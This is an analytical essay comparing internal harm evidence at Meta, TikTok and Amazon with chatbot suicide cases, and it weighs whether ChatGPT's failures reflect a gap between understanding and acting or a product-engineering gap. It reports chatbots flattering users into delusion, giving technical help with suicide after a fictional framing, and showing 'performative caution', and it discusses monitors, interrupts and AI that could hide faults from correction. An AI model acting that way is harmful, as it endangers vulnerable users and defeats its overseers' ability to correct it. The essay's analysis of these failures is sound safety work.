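Meta designed Project Mercury with the survey firm Nielsen in late 2019 to measure the causal effects of using Facebook and Instagram. It planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using both for a month and compare them with people who carried on. In pilot tests, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project.

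A Meta spokesman said the method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). In a statement that Legal Reader quotes, the spokesman, Andy Stone, said the pilot tested whether the design could overcome "expectation effects" and found that it could not. People who have heard that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better after they stop using it because they expect to. Random selection does not remove this problem, because participants know whether they have stopped.

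The objection is reasonable, but it applies to almost any study of this kind. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, asked colleagues whether media coverage could really account for the whole effect. Allcott and colleagues (2020) had also paid American users to leave Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in their reported well-being. That makes Meta's result more believable, although those participants also knew they had given up Facebook. Meta could have asked people beforehand how they expected the break to affect them, then checked whether only those who expected to feel better improved.

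The school districts accuse Meta of lying to the US Senate in December 2020. Senators had asked whether it could determine if heavier use among teenage girls had any correlation with depression or anxiety, and Meta answered "No". The pilot doesn't directly contradict that answer, because the districts don't say that it included teenage girls. But Meta also had research in which young people blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression. Whether or not the answer was literally false, it left out evidence that the senators would have wanted.

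### Warnings to senior managers

In 2018 Meta surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users about "problematic use", meaning a loss of control or feelings of guilt, together with harm to sleep, relationships or work. It found that 3.1 per cent had a severe problem and 55 per cent a mild one. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Sheryl Sandberg, then his deputy, received the results. Meta later published 3.1 per cent as an "upper bound" on problematic use, which is accurate only if the mild cases are excluded.

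Arturo Béjar, who had led Facebook's Protect and Care team and returned as a consultant, emailed Zuckerberg in October 2021. He wrote that 51 per cent of Instagram users reported a bad or harmful experience in the past seven days, and he asked for more money and priority for the work. Clegg had requested more well-being staff in August and sent a smaller request in November. According to the districts' brief, Zuckerberg did not reply to any of these messages and the extra staff did not come. Béjar's email shows that Zuckerberg was told of the problem, but not why he did not reply.

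In a recorded deposition, Zuckerberg explained why he had rejected some other evidence, which concerned image filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery. He said he cared about not restricting how people express themselves. He had not been convinced that the examples were "clear evidence that this was going to be harmful" (Fortune, 2026).

These internal warnings differ from the flags in the suicide cases. People read the warnings and had months to decide how to respond, and none of the warnings identified a particular user who needed immediate help.

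### How certain a classifier had to be

Like the chatbots in these cases, Meta's moderation software can detect signs of risk without automatically acting on them. In sworn answers, Meta said that its classifier for suicide and self-injury automatically deletes a post only if it scores 0.94 or above. Its eating-disorder classifiers never delete posts automatically, whatever the score.

The districts write that Meta leaves a post up even when the software is "93.99% certain". That figure is accurate only if Meta has calibrated the scores, so that about 94 in 100 posts with a score of 0.94 break the rules. But an internal document supports the districts' broader complaint by naming low scores on rule-breaking posts as a "root cause" of the problem. Users, not software, were the first to flag about three-quarters of the self-harm content.

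The districts do not give Meta's reason for choosing 0.94, but they quote its reasons for a similar decision about child-safety classifiers in 2021, when product managers decided against automatic deletion. The managers cited false positives, the harsh penalties that would follow and a shortage of staff to handle appeals. A low threshold for self-harm could lead Meta to delete posts by people who are describing their recovery or asking for help.

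Meta's public figures also made the problem look smaller than its internal ones did. The company reported that at most 0.05 per cent of content broke its suicide and self-harm rules. In a 2021 internal survey of nearly 250,000 users, 6.7 per cent, including 8.4 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds, said they had seen self-harm, or a threat of it, in the past week.

The public figure and the survey figure could both be correct, although the districts call the public one misleading. If 0.05 per cent of the posts people view break the rules, someone who views 140 unrelated posts in a week has about a 7 per cent chance of seeing at least one that does. The survey also counted posts that the rules may allow, such as a cry for help. A parent would still learn much more from the survey figure than from the public one.

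### Posts judged one at a time

Instagram uses separate software to rank posts and to moderate them. The ranking software predicts how a user will respond to each available post, such as whether they will share it or watch to the end, combines these predictions into a score, and shows the post with the highest score. Its inputs include personal details such as how long the user has spent on Instagram's Explore page in the past 84 days. The moderation software checks whether posts break the rules. Meta therefore had detailed information about individual users but used it to choose posts for them, while the moderation software judged the posts themselves.

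Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that the algorithm sometimes pushed content that "in aggregate, could be seen as encouraging suicide". Meta's expert witness on algorithms agreed that harmless-looking posts could add up to something harmful, and that moderation rules alone could not solve this. Software that scores each chatbot message separately has the same weakness as Instagram's system, since neither assesses the sequence of posts or messages.

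Molly Russell, a fourteen-year-old from London, died in 2017. According to evidence at the 2022 inquest into her death, 2,100 of the 16,300 Instagram posts she had saved, liked or shared in her last six months concerned depression, self-harm or suicide.

The coroner found that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He also found that algorithms had shown her some of the material without her asking for it. At the inquest, a Meta executive said most of the posts were safe for people to share, and apologised for some that broke the company's rules.

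These findings carry more weight than allegations in a lawsuit, because the coroner heard from both the family and the companies. But an inquest does not decide legal liability, and the coroner did not find that anyone at Meta knew about Molly while she was alive.

In February 2019, after her father spoke publicly about her death, Instagram promised to remove all graphic images of self-injury. Two months later, its Explore feature was still recommending suicide and self-injury content to more than 315,000 people a day. Clegg wrote that year that the gap between Meta's public commitments and its internal work had "slightly shocked" him.

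### TikTok's missed posts

Fourteen attorneys general sued TikTok in October 2024 after investigating it for more than two years. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reported on internal documents that the states had meant to keep redacted. One internal study examined suicide and self-harm videos that had passed the first round of human moderation, including some that were viewed more than 75,000 times before TikTok removed them.

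TikTok calls the share of rule-breaking content that its moderation misses "leakage". The states allege leakage of about 36 per cent for content that normalises paedophilia and 50 per cent for content that glorifies the sexual assault of minors. In classifier terms, a leakage of 36 per cent is a sensitivity of 64 per cent.

ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that an internal message called the company's moderation figures "largely misleading" because they "do not account for the content that we miss". A company can remove nearly everything it catches and still miss half of what it should catch. Similarly, a chatbot company's count of helpline displays leaves out the conversations where a helpline should have appeared but didn't.

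TikTok replied that the states had picked misleading quotations and taken outdated documents out of context. The leakage figures describe TikTok's software and don't show that an employee knew which teenagers had seen the missed posts.

### Amazon's warning about a product

On 17 March 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration warned Amazon and one of its sellers that people had used a mislabelled chemical product for suicide. The seller withdrew it at once, but Amazon kept selling other brands of the same chemical until at least October 2022, according to the Washington Supreme Court's *Scott v. Amazon.com* (2026).

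On 19 February 2026 the court ruled unanimously that the families of four people who had died could pursue their claims against Amazon. The court had to assume at this stage that the families' allegations were true, so it has not found Amazon responsible for the deaths. The ruling also allows a similar federal case to go ahead (Courthouse News Service, 2026). Families have filed at least ten suits against Amazon since 2022 over deaths in 28 families (Halverson, 2026).

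Amazon says it had no way of knowing which customers were vulnerable. The Electronic Privacy Information Center told the court that Amazon's extensive customer tracking contradicts this. Defence lawyers at Reed Smith criticise the ruling, pointing out that the chemical has legitimate uses and arguing that a suicide should break the chain of causation.

Amazon could have acted on the regulator's letter by withdrawing the chemical from general sale, without having to identify suicidal customers. Chatbot companies rarely have such a simple remedy, although OpenAI did withdraw an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o within about a week.

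### General risks and people in danger

| Evidence | Example | What it can show | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Meta's questions to teenagers | How many people report a problem | Safer settings for everyone |
| Randomised study | Project Mercury | The product's average effect | Redesign or a public warning |
| Moderation error rate | TikTok's leakage | How much harmful content gets through | Better classifiers, more reviewers |
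| Product warning | The regulator's letter to Amazon | That an item is dangerous | Withdrawal from sale |
| Flag on an account | A suicidal message to a chatbot | That one person may be in danger now | A safer reply, or contact with someone who can help |

Evidence about a whole user population cannot replace signals about individual users, or the reverse. Even a flawless Project Mercury would have given Meta only an average effect on mood, without identifying which users to contact. Correct flags on a thousand users would show that those people may be in danger, but not that the product had made any of them worse. OpenAI has had both kinds of evidence. Its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning is population evidence, while the flags in Adam Raine's case, if they date from his lifetime, were signals about one boy.

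Another difference is that ChatGPT generated the replies Adam read, whereas on Instagram and TikTok another person usually makes the post and the company's software decides who sees it. OpenAI can make ChatGPT's replies safer without deleting anyone else's speech, so one of Zuckerberg's reasons for holding back does not apply. But harmful replies are harder to detect in one respect, because each reply is new and cannot be matched against a list of banned posts.

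### The 2026 verdicts and settlements

Juries and governments have now acted on the general evidence against social media companies. A Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google responsible for harming a 20-year-old woman through addictive product design and awarded $6 million (Claims Journal, 2026). In March, a New Mexico jury penalized Meta $375 million in a case about protecting children from online predators. Meta's lawyer had told those jurors that the company works to remove harmful content, discloses the risks and warns users that some harmful content gets through (Fortune).

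The first school district case, brought by Breathitt County, a small district in Kentucky, was due for trial in June. In the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order* (2026), the judge had refused to end the district's claims without a trial. The district had sought more than $60 million, but all four companies settled in May. Fortune reported that the terms were not public and that about 1,200 similar cases remained.

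The states' case against Meta went to trial on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later in a proposed settlement, which needed court approval. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes payments of up to $17 billion over ten years, while Ortutay, Chan and Huamani (2026) put the total at up to $18 billion. The settlement does not directly affect the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

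Most of the terms change the product for every user under eighteen. They include a default two-hour daily limit, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. that only a parent can lift, and an option to turn off the personalised feed. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures.

One term does cover individual signals, requiring Meta to respond within six hours to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content. No chatbot company is known to have accepted so strict a duty for suicide flags. However, Béjar testified that only about 1 per cent of people with bad experiences on Instagram finished a report. Unless the new reporting tool works much better, the deadline will apply to a small fraction of cases. The attorney general's summary lists no deadline for acting on what Meta's own classifiers detect.

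### The case for the companies

A company that studies harm creates evidence that others can use against it. After newspapers reported on the leaked Instagram research in 2021, Zuckerberg suggested to Sandberg and Clegg that Meta should do less research of this kind, and noted that Apple did not seem to do any. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* treats the comparison with Apple as bizarre, but Zuckerberg's reasoning about incentives was sound, because Meta would have faced a much weaker case without its own surveys. OpenAI voluntarily published its estimates of how many of its users were suicidal or psychotic, and Michael Lines's lawyers then cited them in his suit.

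The science is also less settled than the leaked slides suggest. Unhappiness may lead teenagers to use Instagram more, and teenagers may not know what caused their feelings. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people, so this result does not rule out harm from Instagram in a case like Molly Russell's. But it does give a manager honest grounds to doubt that Instagram harms teenagers in general. Such doubts are much less relevant to a chatbot company that has read a user's plan to die, because the company needs to help that person whatever caused the crisis.

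Firms did act on some warnings. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) lists stricter default content settings for teenagers, faster handling of reports from schools, and AI products designed to respond safely to prompts about suicide and self-harm. Facebook's programme for detecting suicidal posts is an older example.

Meta was slow to make teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default, although it estimated that doing so would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. In August 2020 its policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended the change. The growth team opposed it, predicting 2.2 per cent fewer daily teenage users after five years, and Meta did not launch it that year.

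In 2021 Meta introduced a weaker version for new users under sixteen, who could still choose a public account when signing up. The districts say Meta did not extend private accounts to all teenagers until the end of 2024. They multiply the daily figure by 365 and blame the first year's delay for 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors". But the original estimate, as they first describe it, was not limited to messages from adults. Even so, Meta knew the likely benefit of a workable fix and waited more than four years to apply it fully.

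## Is this a gap between understanding and acting, or a gap in product engineering?

At Meta and TikTok, people read the evidence of harm and decided how to respond. In the chatbot cases, software detected the danger, and commentators disagree about what kind of failure followed. Some see a gap between understanding and acting, in which ChatGPT represented the danger and could have replied better but didn't. Others see an ordinary engineering fault, in which OpenAI ran a detector that had no effect on the chat.

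The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Engineers can write a rule that acts on a risk flag, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a language model acts on risk it has represented internally.

### The knowing-doing reading

The argument rests on three claims about Adam Raine's last exchange with ChatGPT: the model represented the danger he was in, it could have given a better reply, and it gave him technical help anyway. If all three are true, understanding a person's interests is not enough to make a model act on them. One genuine case would show this, so the argument does not need a high failure rate.

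The second claim is easy to support, because three weeks earlier ChatGPT had at first resisted a question about a method and given crisis resources. The first claim is harder to support because, although Adam's words were explicit, nobody outside OpenAI can examine what GPT-4o represented when it replied.

The idea that an AI could understand what people want and still not act on it predates today's chatbots. In 2013 Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, published "The genie knows, but doesn't care", an essay answering people who thought that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to understand what its makers wanted. Bensinger agreed that it would understand, but he argued that this better understanding would not replace the goals its makers had set earlier, with an imperfect grasp of human values.

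Bensinger was writing about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, whose programmers had written its goals in code. Language models get their behaviour from training instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the idea to chatbots in *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a gap between "understanding what actions are good, and being animated to perform good actions".

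Their main example is delusion rather than suicide. They imagine a man called John who agrees that flattering people on the edge of psychosis is harmful, then flatters his own friends who are in that state. They would not give John great power, however well he treated everyone else. The comparison assumes that John can tell which friends are at risk. If he couldn't, he would be ignorant rather than indifferent, and the same is true of a chatbot that misses the signs.

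Yudkowsky and Soares also use the case of Allan Brooks, who broke free of his delusion partly by asking a second chatbot (Google's Gemini, according to Fortune), which quickly identified ChatGPT's claims as baseless. *New York Times* journalists found that the second chatbot could be drawn into similar delusions. A model can therefore judge a conversation correctly from outside and still fail when it is taking part in one, although its judgement may also change once it takes part.

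Soares applied the argument to Adam's death in a September 2025 interview with *The Guardian*. He said that ChatGPT's makers had not intended such behaviour, and that the case showed the seed of a problem that would become catastrophic if AIs grew smarter.

### The engineering reading

If the gap is in product engineering, saying that the AI knew and didn't care misdescribes the product. A moderation classifier has no aims, and its score has no effect until an engineer writes a rule that uses it. The language model was following instructions to stay in the conversation.

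The crisis referrals had no separate mechanism either. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that the logic for directing people to a helpline "is built into model behavior", so a referral could disappear if the effect of the model's training weakened in a long chat.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who studied Brooks's conversations, comes close to this reading. He ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released publicly. According to Futurism, the classifiers flagged more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 per cent for affirming his "uniqueness". Adler complained that nobody at OpenAI seemed to be using "the safety tools they built".

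Those percentages need a comparison with ordinary chats. If ChatGPT agreed nearly as often with everyone, the classifiers would not have distinguished Brooks's chats well from other users'. Adler also ran the classifiers afterwards, as the Raines' lawyers may have done with Adam's messages, so the result shows only what OpenAI could have detected.

The engineering explanation is weaker for the content of the replies. OpenAI's rules required the model to stay in the conversation but prohibited it from enabling self-harm. The model broke that prohibition when it offered to help Adam write a farewell letter, so the rules cannot fully explain the offer.

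### What each reading predicts

| Question | If the main fault is a knowing-doing gap | If the main fault is in the engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Would an interrupt have prevented the harm? | Partly: the chat would stop, but the model would still write harmful replies before then | Largely |
| Do new instructions alone change the replies? | Not reliably | Yes, if the old instructions produced them |
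| Do later models with similar understanding act better? | Only if training changes how they act | Only if the instructions or the surrounding software change |
| Does the gap appear where there is no classifier? | Yes | No |

### Connecting the flag to an interrupt

An interrupt, a rule that stops or replaces the chatbot's reply when a flag arrives, could have changed several of these conversations. If software had handed Adam's chat to a person on 22 March, when he reported his first attempt, ChatGPT could not have written the next three weeks of replies in that chat. Joshua Enneking and Zane Shamblin stated their plans plainly, so an interrupt could have acted on their messages too. But Joe Ceccanti never told ChatGPT that he was suicidal, so an interrupt would have had nothing to act on in his reported messages. It would also have missed Adam's final photograph if it relied on the image's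 reported score of zero.

Nobody can say whether Adam would have lived. He could have opened a new chat, and OpenAI says he found information elsewhere. The case for blocking particular replies is stronger than the case for ending chats. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025), the suicide-prevention expert Dr Whiteside says reducing access to a person's preferred method is one of the most effective forms of prevention. She wants chatbots to block advice on methods "every time" and guide people towards human support.

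Automatic interrupts are feasible. In *AI and Suicide*, the blogger Gyges describes one on the website of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, where a separate program cuts off answers that might seem critical of China. By Gyges's rough estimate, it stops half of all English answers to questions about the country. The model that DeepSeek lets people download has no such program. A company can therefore add an interrupt without fixing the model, but a crude one can block many harmless answers.

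An interrupt could work whether the problem is a gap between understanding and acting or a gap in product engineering, so its success would not settle which reading is correct.

### Changing only the instructions

Researchers can test the effect of instructions by changing only the system prompt. Lalwani and Salam (2026), in *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, gave six models 80 invented messages about stress, body image, loneliness and substance use. Each message asked the model to go along with something unhealthy. Each model answered every message with no system prompt, with a prompt to be "supportive, empathetic, and friendly", and with a prompt to "strongly validate the user's feelings". GPT-4o scored all 1,440 replies from 0 to 2 on six measures, and its scores agreed reasonably well with human ratings of a sample.

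| Measure | No prompt | Supportive | Strongly validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising risk | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| Suggesting human or professional help | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| Declining unsafe requests | 1.44 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| Empathy | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.84 |

Ordinary friendliness made the replies only slightly less safe, but strong validation made them much less safe. Some models gave a short warning and then detailed help with the harmful plan. Lalwani and Salam call this "performative caution". ChatGPT's mixture of crisis referrals and harmful replies in Adam's case looks similar.

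The evidence so far favours the product engineering explanation, since a three-sentence prompt from a developer was enough to make models less safe. But this happened mostly in four of the six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2 stayed about as safe under all three prompts, so a model's training also affects how much harm a bad instruction can do.

Instructions can also improve replies. Goel and colleagues worked with clinicians to write a protocol for how a model should acknowledge a disclosure, check immediate safety and direct the person to support. They tested it on posts about self-harm, in samples that over-represented posts the models had refused to engage with. The share of replies that named suicide or self-harm rose from 55 to 99 per cent for Phi-4-mini and from 74 to nearly 100 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The models' weights had not changed and nobody had labelled the posts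 for them, so they were already capable of the better replies.

That finding supports part of each reading. The knowing-doing reading describes a model that can reply well but does so only when someone spells out how. But the remedy was a page of text that any product team could have added, which fits the product engineering reading.

Shorter instructions have a poorer record. GPT-4o gave a simulated user a dangerous fact despite an instruction in its prompt not to enable suicidal ideation. In April 2025, after an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI removed a line telling the model to "match the user's vibe" and told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Yudkowsky and Soares point out that flattery continued for months. The effect of the new wording is unclear, though, because flattery may still have become less common and OpenAI withdrew the update at about the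 same time.

The clinicians' protocol may have worked better than a ban because it specified what the model should do as well as what it should avoid, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Later models and their training

GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than 6 per cent of the time in tests designed to elicit them, down from 14.5 per cent, according to an OpenAI announcement that Yudkowsky and Soares quote. OpenAI had taught the model not to agree too readily by adding training examples that would normally lead a model to do so. The company also reported fewer unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm in later models.

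The improvement suggests that training can change how a model acts, but the cause is unclear because GPT-5 was also more capable and may have understood users better. Platformer reported that OpenAI responded to the harm by changing both the Model Spec and the model, so OpenAI's results reflect both new instructions and new training.

The evidence also comes largely from OpenAI. Georgetown Law (2025) criticises the company for not explaining in detail how it identified problematic exchanges. In a post quoted by Santa Clara University, Adler warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good.

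In independent tests, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues compared five models on messages from people in crisis and found large differences. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful replies to 1.92 per cent of messages about self-harm and to under 1 per cent in every other category. Another model gave harmful replies to 28.3 per cent of messages about self-harm. Such a large difference probably reflects training, but the researchers did not measure whether the two models recognised the danger equally well.

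Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 is better controlled because it changed only the extra training given to one model. The best training material almost eliminated misbehaviour in fictional tests. Nobody has published the same experiment for conversations about suicide.

Newer models still fail. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes conversations between chatbots on the market and a simulated teenage girl with suicidal thoughts. Grok 4.3 gave two crisis lines and validated a harmful belief in the same reply. Gemini described her wish to escape as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions, but did not refer her to help. These are single examples, so they don't show how often such replies occur, but they are the same kind of reply Alice Carrier received in 2025.

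### Models with no classifier

An unconnected detector is probably not the whole problem, because open models that can run without any company's moderation software also give faulty replies. Goel and colleagues tested Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B on posts from a Reddit forum on suicide. When the models had no special instructions, about half of their replies had at least one fault. The most common fault was inattention to what the person had disclosed.

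Some of these faults look like failures of recognition. Judd and colleagues found that the open model OLMo-2-32b acknowledged risk in 85 per cent of opening exchanges when a simulated client disclosed past self-injury without suicidal intent, but in only 27 per cent when the client disclosed past suicidal thoughts. Suicidal thoughts are the more directly relevant disclosure, so a model that often fails to acknowledge them may not have understood them.

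Other replies look more like a gap between understanding and acting. Goel and colleagues traced which internal features influenced 20 especially inattentive replies from three very small models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, features for suicide risk activated features for crisis resources, but a separate pattern for writing a supportive letter shaped the reply. In Llama-3.2-1B, features for suicide led to features for depression and then to an apology in the style of a web forum. The researchers describe the work as exploratory, and another language model named the features, so the findings suggest a mechanism but don't prove one.

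Product engineering therefore cannot fully explain the gap, because models also reply badly to suicidal messages in experiments where there is no flag to ignore. However, these experiments used single posts or simulated clients, and most of the faults were far milder than giving technical help with a suicide.

### The mixed reading

The two explanations are compatible. A missing interrupt would explain why nothing stopped Adam's chat after he reported an attempt, while training and the instructions would explain what ChatGPT wrote as the chat continued.

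The blogger Gyges argues roughly that this is a gap in product engineering, writing that OpenAI's software had classified Adam's chats as clear suicide risks but had nothing to cut him off and no way to follow up. This assumes that the software flagged the chats as they happened, which has not been established. But Gyges also says that a model that coaches someone through suicide is a failure of "the technology itself", because training should have made it refuse. Gyges cites GPT-5's different behaviour as evidence that OpenAI could have built a safer model.

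The training failure has a commercial side. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites Oxford Internet Institute research that found that training language models to be warm made them less reliable. Many users loved GPT-4o's manner and protested when OpenAI tried to withdraw the model. OpenAI has acknowledged that reducing flattery can reduce user satisfaction. A company that rewards replies people like may get a model that agrees with them when they are in danger, even though nobody asked for that.

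The two readings overlap if their terms are defined broadly. Every chatbot failure is an engineering failure if "engineering" includes training, and nearly every one is a knowing-doing gap if that means any bad reply from a model that could describe a good one. The useful distinction is how predictably someone could fix the fault. A programmer who adds an interrupt can test that it fires whenever the score passes the threshold, while an engineer who retrains a model can measure an improvement but cannot be sure it will hold in a seven-month conversation.

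An explanation with two causes can be made to fit almost any outcome, so it needs testable predictions. Adding an interrupt should shorten dangerous chats without changing what the model writes before the interrupt triggers, but no company has published a test of this. Retraining should improve the replies even when the interrupt is off, and the results for GPT-5 and Claude provide some support for this.

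### Does "caring" mean more than acting reliably?

In ordinary speech, caring about someone includes a feeling. A contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* argues that an AI shows "only the simulation of empathy and care", no matter what test it passes. On that view, a chatbot never really hears the person talking to it.

A lack of feelings is a poor explanation of these deaths, though it may be a good reason not to use a chatbot as a therapist. ChatGPT suggested a safety plan and a helpline to Alice Carrier in March 2024, but in July 2025 it encouraged her to keep talking. If ChatGPT has no feelings, it had none on either occasion, so their absence cannot account for the difference between the replies.

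"Caring" can also describe a pattern of behaviour. Someone who cares about a friend's safety will protect it in situations that no rule covers, and even when doing so is impolite or goes against a direct request. A person who only follows a checklist may do equally well until something happens that is not on it. Calling someone caring in this sense therefore implies a prediction about how they will act in unfamiliar situations, as well as a description of how they have acted so far.

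Researchers can test that prediction in a chatbot without settling whether the model feels anything. They can train the model on obvious crisis messages, then test it on an indirect question, a request framed as fiction or a months-long chat. If its replies remain safe, it does everything "caring" would require in practice. GPT-4o failed that kind of test in Adam's case, when it stopped resisting after one sentence about a character.

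Joe Carlsmith, an alignment researcher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay, doubts that safe behaviour requires humanlike motives. He compares a language model to image-classification software, which makes mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough for real use. He cares that the system rejects dangerous options on the inputs it actually receives.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, sets a much higher standard for a superintelligence. They write that "A handful of humanlike drives does not add up to human-friendly outcomes", and argue that people would flourish in the long run only if the system cared specifically about their flourishing. The disagreement is mainly about how powerful the system is, because a chatbot only has to choose a safe reply, while a superintelligence acting on slightly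 wrong goals could reshape the world to fit those goals.

### What follows for more capable systems

Yudkowsky and Soares treat these cases as early evidence about all AI trained by current methods. They are concerned that the harm occurred even though the models seemed to know better and the companies were trying to prevent it. They expect companies to suppress such behaviour eventually, but think the underlying problem would remain.

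In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the harmful behaviour on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, which includes driving users to suicide, is no evidence of alien motives because it is rare and resembles what some humans do. They also argue that developers make AI safer as they make other technologies safer, by releasing it, finding faults and correcting them. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

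The complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable has some merit here. If continued flattery counts as evidence for the theory but a successful fix doesn't count against it, chatbot behaviour can never be evidence against it. Carlsmith writes, more gently, that people who learn from AI's bad behaviour should also learn from its good behaviour. By that standard, the better replies of later models are modest evidence that training can close the gap between understanding and acting.

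Whether the behaviour is human or alien matters less than Barnett and colleagues suggest. A reader of their essay commented that a human with superhuman abilities could also be dangerous. S.K., who annotated the essay on LessWrong, adds that GPT-4o's flattery clearly violated OpenAI's own Model Spec. OpenAI had written down how it wanted the model to behave and trained it to behave differently, which is a problem whether or not the model's motives resemble human ones.

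Correcting faults after release also requires someone to notice them. In several of these cases, OpenAI could have learned of the failure only after the user had died and relatives had found the chats. This approach worked in that later models improved, but it was slow, and people died in the meantime. It would not work for a system that could hide its faults or prevent its developers from correcting them.

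The death cases provide little evidence about whether systems like Bensinger's genie, which pursues its own goal with great skill, are likely. Nothing in the published chats shows ChatGPT pursuing a plan against Adam. Yudkowsky and Soares note that chatbots do not seem strategic about causing psychosis. If ChatGPT holds a wealthy user's attention, for example, it does not try to get him to pay other vulnerable people to chat with it. But the cases are evidence against the assumption that a model will treat people well without further work if it understands them well enough.
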